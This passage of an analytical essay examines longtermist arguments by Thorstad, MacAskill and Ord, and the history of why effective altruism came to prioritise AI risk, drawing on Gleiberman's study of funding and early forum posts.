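Thorstad finds this short on detail. Future technology will probably be more powerful than ours, so the reasoning that makes the present look dangerous could make the future look worse. On unity, he argues that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would give a government at most twenty times as many people to protect. Even if it then cared about safety twenty times as much, that would fall far short of cutting the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000, a reduction by a factor of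 more than 1,600. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, since it could spread to those planets too.

Thorstad thinks an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner does better. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible society spends more on safety. Thorstad objects that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk, and that safety research can be dangerous too. For example, a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Each country would also prefer the others to pay for safety.

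These doubts seem fair, but they leave out a possibility that many longtermists take seriously, which is that a single authority with advanced AI might be able to control every other risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and sets it aside as too large for the paper. For people who prioritise AI, it may be the main reason to expect the danger to end, though such an authority could also be a permanent tyranny.

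Someone who gives the time of perils only a one-in-ten chance can still value the cut in risk in the example above at about 14 centuries. The objection defeats the astronomical claim only for someone who thinks lasting safety is very unlikely. Thorstad himself has described it as one of several discounts that might together justify rejecting longtermism.

### Values that could last forever

*What We Owe the Future* gives AI a second role. MacAskill judges a long-term change by three things: its significance (how much better or worse it makes the world while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts), and its contingency (how far it depended on what people did). If a law lasts 1,000 years but would have passed ten years later anyway, the people who passed it can take credit for only ten of those years.

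MacAskill's main example of contingency is the abolition of slavery. Slavery had existed in most parts of the world for thousands of years, and it was still very profitable when Britain turned against it. Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, MacAskill argues that economic change did not make abolition inevitable, and that the campaign, which began with a small number of Quakers, could have failed. This can't be tested, and some historians give economics a larger role. But MacAskill's argument requires only a reasonable chance that the modern world could have had much worse values than it does.

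Values have so far remained open to change, because rulers die or are defeated by rivals, and later generations come to believe something else. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union brought back forced labour on an enormous scale in the twentieth century, but both regimes eventually fell. Confucianism, which Chinese emperors made their official philosophy about two thousand years ago, also lost that position. Value lock-in is a state in which such changes stop for an extremely long time. MacAskill thinks AI could bring it about, either by taking power itself or by enforcing a dictator's ideology, as he also discusses in his paper with Greaves.

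MacAskill therefore asks not only whether people would survive a takeover but also how good the civilisation that followed would be. He doesn't want today's longtermists to lock in their own values either, since those are probably mistaken too. He wants the world to keep its options open while people work out what is right.

The danger of lock-in only partly answers Thorstad's objection. If humanity is likely to die out within a few centuries, better values will do good for only that long. MacAskill's case for an enormous benefit is therefore strongest if the same technology that locks in values also ends the danger of extinction.

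### The most influential time in history

Three years before his book came out, MacAskill (2019) doubted that our time was so special. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he called a time influential if a longtermist would most like to have extra resources to use directly then. Someone in 1600 would have done better to pass their money on to us than to try to shape the distant future, because they had never heard of AI or population ethics. Our descendants may likewise think that we should have passed our money on to them.

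MacAskill also argued from probability. If civilisation may last a million centuries, and the most influential one is somewhere in the first tenth, the chance that it is ours starts at about 1 in 100,000. The arguments about AI and extinction raise that chance, but people who lived through the rise of Christianity or the world wars would also have had good reasons to think their time was decisive. He guessed that this kind of evidence turns up by mistake about one time in a hundred, so it can raise the probability by a factor of only about 100, to 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%.

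Ord replied under the post that the conclusion depended mostly on the starting probability. An early extinction or permanent lock-in rules out a later one, so early centuries should start with a higher probability than late ones. Humanity has gone 2,000 centuries without such an event, and a standard rule then gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. Ord preferred to count people instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figure to about 5%, or 2.5% on a stricter version of the rule. He thought the evidence could easily raise it above 10%, and in 2020 he told an interviewer that the chance that this was the hinge of history was something like three-quarters.

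MacAskill agreed that early generations deserve more weight, but less than the rule gives them. He pointed out that under the same rule, the first human would have had to assume a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord answered that he would apply the rule only to events that make later ones impossible.

Neither starting point is obviously right, and both men said choosing one is difficult. They knew the same arguments about AI and still disagreed widely. The disagreement mattered in practice, because if a better time to act is coming, longtermists should save money and build their movement instead of spending everything on present risks. Still, MacAskill thought even a 0.1% chance might justify a lot of direct work, given the stakes. Someone who distrusts small probabilities of huge benefits will find this argument less convincing than Ord's case.

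### MacAskill's views since 2022

MacAskill now expects powerful AI much sooner. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI able to speed up research could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. MacAskill thought this was probably three to seven years away. In a November 2025 interview with Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he said that forecasters with good track records expected AI to match people at essentially all mental tasks in the early 2030s.

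MacAskill also worries about more than losing control of AI. He and Moorhouse include new weapons, dictatorships that use AI, and how to treat digital beings that may deserve moral concern. They argue that people can't always leave such problems for future AI to solve. This view is in tension with his 2019 scepticism that we live at the most influential time in history, since a decade in which humanity has to settle all of this would be a strong candidate.

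*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by MacAskill, written partly with Moorhouse, argues that longtermists have paid too much attention to survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but its future if it survives would have only 10% of the value of the best possible one. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best possible value (20% of 10%). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as much. The calculation depends on a demanding idea of how good the future could be, and a larger problem isn't always one that people can do more about. It is hard to see what a donor should fund to make a good civilisation a great one, especially if nobody yet knows what a great one would be like.

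Much of MacAskill's work in 2026 has been about this period of rapid change. Forethought, the research group where he now works, lists articles by him on what character AI systems should have and whether they should sometimes help society without being asked. In October he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed how donors could pay for AI labour during an intelligence explosion (Forethought, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, 2026).

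### Whether the case for AI work still needs longtermism

When Mounk asked about the change from bed nets to long-term risks, MacAskill first discussed people alive today, and then future generations. He said that the dangers are likely enough, and so few people work on them, that the benefit to the present generation "may rival bed nets", though the evidence is less certain. He estimated the risk of losing control of AI in a way that involves mass violence or mass harm at between 1% and 10%.

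A rough check on this claim can use Greaves and MacAskill's figures: a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe and a cost of $1 billion to remove a hundredth of that risk. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, spending $100 this way saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third as many as spending it on bed nets. With a 1% risk, it saves 0.08 lives, about three times as many as bed nets, and with a 10% risk, about thirty times as many.

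The claim is therefore plausible, but it relies on the same guess about what $1 billion can achieve. If the risk were 1% and the money removed only a thousandth of it, AI work would again be less cost-effective than bed nets. The comparison also overstates the case for AI work, because a catastrophe might not kill everyone, and bed nets mostly save young children, who have more years to lose.

If the guess is roughly right, a donor can put AI safety ahead of bed nets without accepting longtermism, the time of perils or any view about how many people will live in a million years. Thorstad also says that some work on existential risk may be so cost-effective that its benefits to people alive now justify it, and that his models do little to weaken the case for such work.

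Longtermism still affects how much people should spend and on what. A donor who cares only about people alive today has good reason to help stop AI from killing them, and fairly good reason to help stop a dictator from using AI to rule them. That donor has much less reason to spend money on influencing who will own other solar systems, or on making a surviving civilisation better than merely good.

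## Does the record support their account?

The three explanations imply different evidence. If the reasoning explanation is right, we should find people who doubted the case for working on existential risk, heard the arguments, and changed their minds before anyone paid them to. If the funding explanation is right, interest should have grown after the large grants, especially among people who depended on them. If the early-agenda explanation is right, the leaders should have cared about existential risk before they campaigned on poverty, and known that they were giving the public a different impression.

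Much of the early evidence, including most of the dates up to 2016 in this table, comes from a 2023 paper by Mollie Gleiberman, a critic who was then a doctoral student in Antwerp. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, she argues that EA's interest in AI and existential risk is as old as the movement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Ord and Bostrom meet in Oxford and begin to discuss existential risk |
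| 2007 | Ord, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, informally launches Giving What We Can on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians |
| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill launch it formally |
| 2012 | They and two colleagues found the Centre for Effective Altruism; MacAskill comments on existential risk in two forums |
| 2015 | MacAskill publishes *Doing Good Better* |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, makes AI safety a priority; 80,000 Hours puts AI at the top of its list of problems |
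| 2017 | MacAskill turns his own work towards the long term |
| 2019 | Greaves and MacAskill release the first version of their paper |
| 2020 | Ord publishes *The Precipice* |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund starts giving, with MacAskill as an adviser; he publishes *What We Owe the Future* |

The paper and the two books came after their authors had committed themselves, so these works can't be what first persuaded them. They may show that the authors had good reasons, and they may have persuaded other people.

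Ord learned of existential risk about four years before he had the idea for Giving What We Can, so when he calls himself reluctant, he can't mean that he discovered the topic late. In the acknowledgements of *The Precipice*, which Gleiberman quotes, he says he thinks Bostrom introduced him to it "the day we met", and that they have talked about it ever since. Gleiberman also points out that Ord and Bostrom were working together by 2004, but their paper from that year was about human enhancement, so it is weak evidence that Ord already put existential risk first.

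### One message for the public and another for the core

Gleiberman followed EA's online forums for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. She also used web archives to recover deleted pages and traced grants between organisations. She did not interview anyone because she expected members to be less candid with an outsider than with one another.

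She concludes that EA had two versions from the start. In books, talks and newspaper columns it was a movement against global poverty, while its leaders and most committed members discussed AI and existential risk among themselves. Both versions used the same words, such as "impartiality", which in public meant caring about people wherever they live and in the core meant caring about them whenever they live. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, which takes in a wide audience and leads a few people to the core.

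Gleiberman thinks the shared vocabulary made an unrelated agenda look like the next step. An effective altruist could answer that it was the next step, because someone who accepts that distance in space doesn't matter has some reason to ask whether distance in time does. The vocabulary would be the same either way, so it can't settle this. It matters more whether the leaders had already decided on the answer and weren't saying so.

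Her best evidence that some of them had is an exchange on Felicifia in 2011. A high-school student remarked that the careers group, which later became 80,000 Hours, always talked about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was exactly right. The leader said the group should talk about lives saved with its "public face", let its most committed members hear about existential risk, and send resources to that cause later "if some excellent x-risk opportunity arises".

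That is a plan that told the public less than it told insiders. But the same person estimated that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk, and an early agenda among the leaders doesn't explain how most of the members were later persuaded. The plan also depended on a good opportunity turning up, which fits MacAskill's claim that there was little worth funding in those years.

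Other quotations in the study are blunter but are weaker evidence about the founders. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called existential risk "the actual plot" and valued the rest of EA only for the people it would bring in. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that even people who, like him, supported AI risk charities thought they should be fairly quiet about it in public. Both men had a lot of influence on EA, but neither founded Giving What We Can, and they wrote years after it began.

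In choosing her texts, Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about how to present EA, so she was bound to find many people discussing presentation. Her sample can't show what share of the core put existential risk first in any given year.

Gleiberman writes that effective altruists who embrace longtermism do so "out of genuine conviction", and she accuses no one of bad faith. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who relies heavily on Gleiberman, goes much further. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she says the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and new members. Her evidence includes something MacAskill wrote in 2012.

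### MacAskill's comments of 2012

MacAskill was still called Will Crouch when he made the two comments. He wrote on 4 June 2012, in a Felicifia thread about giving to the Centre for Effective Altruism, that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animal suffering. Gleiberman quotes him as saying that they then "hear, take seriously, and often are convinced by the arguments" for reducing existential risk.

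This comment supports two of the explanations. It shows that a founder knew in the movement's first year where many recruits ended up, as the early-agenda explanation predicts. But he also says that arguments moved them, and he said so four years before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority.

MacAskill made the November comment on LessWrong, under his post *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*. A reader had asked about the "poor meat eater problem", the worry that people saved from poverty will eat more meat, causing more animals to suffer. MacAskill answered that saving a life also speeds up technological progress very slightly, and that this benefit lasts until the end of civilisation, while factory farming will probably disappear within a few centuries. He suggested that if the benefit to the person saved is N, the harm to animals might be 10N and the benefit from faster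 progress 1,000N "or something". He added in brackets that "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", reducing existential risk is far more important than relieving poverty.

The Techdirt article quotes the condition in its body but drops it at the end, where it presents MacAskill as simply declaring that "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". The shortened version reads as a confession rather than a remark about what follows from some arguments, and Weiss-Blatt uses it to support her claim that the founders were deceiving people.

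Even with the condition restored, the comment does not fit well with a simple story of late conversion. MacAskill was already counting effects on the far future as the main benefit of saving someone from malaria, and he cited Bostrom for the argument. He also said that people who start thinking about EA quite commonly end up putting existential risk at or near the top of their priorities.

However, the comment fits well with the more detailed account he gave in the 2022 interview. He recalled accepting the size of the future early, but doubting that direct work on extinction would do more for it than economic growth. In the 2012 comment, he defended poverty relief on the grounds that it speeds up progress, which is close to what someone with that doubt would say. He had no book on longtermism to promote at the time.

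The same *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* post reports a May 2012 survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, in which 34% planned to give to work on existential risk and 61% to global poverty. Those percentages represent only about nine and sixteen people, and the members had joined a group that was open to any cause. Still, a sizeable minority already favoured work on existential risk when it had hardly any funding.

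### What *Doing Good Better* left out

By the time MacAskill wrote his first book, he took existential risk seriously enough to consider donating to reduce it. In December 2013, he explained in *Where I'm giving and why* that he had donated to several poverty charities to show his support for them. But he thought other options had higher expected value, and his three favourites were the Centre for Effective Altruism, a new EA fund, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He judged the Centre for Effective Altruism best for a donation as small as his.

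*Doing Good Better* came out in 2015 and had only a little about global catastrophic risks. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this was because he didn't want the book to be too broad, his publishers were afraid it would seem "too weird", and it wasn't clear what he could tell readers to do about existential risk. He admitted that a book that fully represented his and his colleagues' views would have covered more. He said that in 2014 he would have put global health, animal welfare and existential risk on an equal footing.

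These reasons are believable, though some are weaker than they look. MacAskill says the publishers objected to more material on animals, so their caution explains only indirectly why existential risk got little space. Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, another popular book on EA from 2015, ended with a chapter on existential risk and friendly AI, so at least one publisher was willing to print such material. Singer was much better known, however, and he told readers not to mind if these discussions led in strange directions. The lack of anything to recommend is a better reason, but in 2013 MacAskill had named a research centre to give to, even if it had little use for most readers' money.

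His explanation answers the charge of lying, since an author can write about one part of what he believes, and MacAskill discussed the rest under his own name in public forums. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that readers got a misleading picture of the movement they were joining. He made that problem worse in 2022 with some of his publicity for *What We Owe the Future*. In one piece that Gleiberman quotes, he wrote that he "didn't always buy these ideas" and that his first book was "all about" helping the extreme poor. This account of how his views changed is much neater than the one he gave 80,000 Hours.

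Some recruits noticed the gap. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, learned at an Oxford conference that the movement's core mostly favoured work on the far future. He agreed with them, but the arrangement reminded him, "with some exaggeration", of a conspiracy or a church. Another member wrote on the EA Forum that they had taken several years to come round to longtermism but had never felt duped. By 2019 a guide for local groups advised members to mention AI early, so that newcomers wouldn't suspect a bait and switch.

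### What the money can explain

The dates rule out the simplest version of the funding explanation, that large grants got Ord and MacAskill interested in existential risk. Ord had discussed it for thirteen years before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, and MacAskill had taken it seriously for several years. The FTX Future Fund came five years after MacAskill changed his focus.

The funder Open Philanthropy also seems to have changed its mind partly through argument. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for recommending bed nets, with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In its *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), recorded that January, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against Yudkowsky that existential risks don't deserve special weight over other global catastrophes. He said that once the damage is unprecedented, it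 is very speculative to say which disasters would be existential.

That July, GiveWell (2014) published a blog post in which a staff member said that most of its impact may come from effects on future generations. The writer said that without this belief they would probably favour aid to the developing world, and that most of the staff would accept most of the post. Open Philanthropy then made AI a priority in 2016. Gleiberman's sources for that decision include Karnofsky's post *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. So if donors' wishes explain why the movement changed, those wishes came partly from arguments.

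But donors can change a movement without converting its founders, by deciding which of its ideas get money for jobs, institutes and publicity. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), Crary describes something like this in animal protection, where organisations have had to fit their missions to EA's measures of effectiveness to secure funding. She says animal advocates object, but often keep quiet for fear of alienating funders who admire EA. Her example is about animals rather than AI, and people who keep quiet are hard to count, but if she is right, outsiders could mistake their silence for agreement.

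Gleiberman's list of grants shows how this could work for longtermism. Open Philanthropy offered university lecturers roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach courses on EA or longtermism. It gave $8.9 million for a shared office near Harvard and $22.8 million to buy and renovate a manor house outside Oxford for events. A contest offered students prizes of up to $15,000 for essays about *The Precipice*, and the FTX Foundation funded five planned blog prizes of $100,000 each. Gleiberman also describes a 17-year-old who, within about a year of joining, received work experience at Bostrom's institute, a university scholarship and a $50,000 fellowship.

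A student in that position may be sincere, but they will meet many clever people whose job is to develop the case for longtermism and few whose job is to find its mistakes. The arguments may be what persuades them, but the money determines which arguments they hear and who is there to answer their questions. Critics can make this point without claiming that anyone changed their mind for a salary.

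The dates fit this version quite well. Gleiberman puts the leaders' more open support for AI safety at around 2016 and 2017, just after Open Philanthropy's decision, and 80,000 Hours moved AI to the top of its list in the same year as that decision. We would expect this timing if money helped an old idea become the movement's public priority. But it could also be a coincidence, or everyone could have been responding to the same progress in AI, such as AlphaGo, which appeared in 2016.

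Grants like these don't show that longtermism got most of the money. Gleiberman doesn't add up EA's spending by cause, and expensive buildings attract more attention than bed nets. In 2022 MacAskill wrote that Giving What We Can had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for bed nets, deworming and other causes. Even if most of EA's money was still going to global health, the funding explanation could be right about EA's ideas, because fellowships, unlike bed nets, support people who will argue about priorities for years.

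### Who did the reasoning

Some members have explained in public why they changed their minds. *Revisiting why global poverty* (2022) revises its writer's earlier case for putting poverty first, which was that so little was known about how to reduce existential risk. It argues that the earlier case overlooked the value of funding research into what would help. Other people had since funded that research, and by 2022 there were much better options. This is close to MacAskill's point about tractability, and a plausible reason for a careful person to switch.

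Other people relied more on trust. In 2020 Austin Chen, who later co-founded the forecasting site Manifold Markets, wrote that "basically all the smart EA people I trust" seemed to be longtermists. He found the view well argued, but felt "a vague obligation to join in too". Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, argued in 2018 that the most involved people favoured AI because they were better placed to judge the reasons for and against it. That may be true, but a group would also believe this about its insiders if newcomers were simply copying them.

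Deferring to better-informed people is often sensible, because nobody can check every argument about AI, pandemics and population ethics alone. But deference makes agreement weaker evidence for longtermism. If a hundred people accept longtermism because they trust the same five, their agreement reflects at most five independent judgements, and fewer if those five also rely on one another.

Support for AI work could also have grown in EA surveys because people who disagreed left, even if nobody changed their mind. Gleiberman reports that many who at first resisted the focus on AI seem to have drifted away after 2018, while still believing in effective giving. The 2017 survey found that newcomers typically favoured work on poverty and moved to other causes later, but comparing new and long-standing members can't by itself show how much of the difference came from people changing their minds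 and how much from people leaving.

MacAskill seems to have relied on other people's judgement for some time. He told 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, that in 2017 he wanted to "figure this all out" for himself, which suggests that he hadn't fully done so before. By then Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a priority, and 80,000 Hours was already telling people that AI was the world's most pressing problem.
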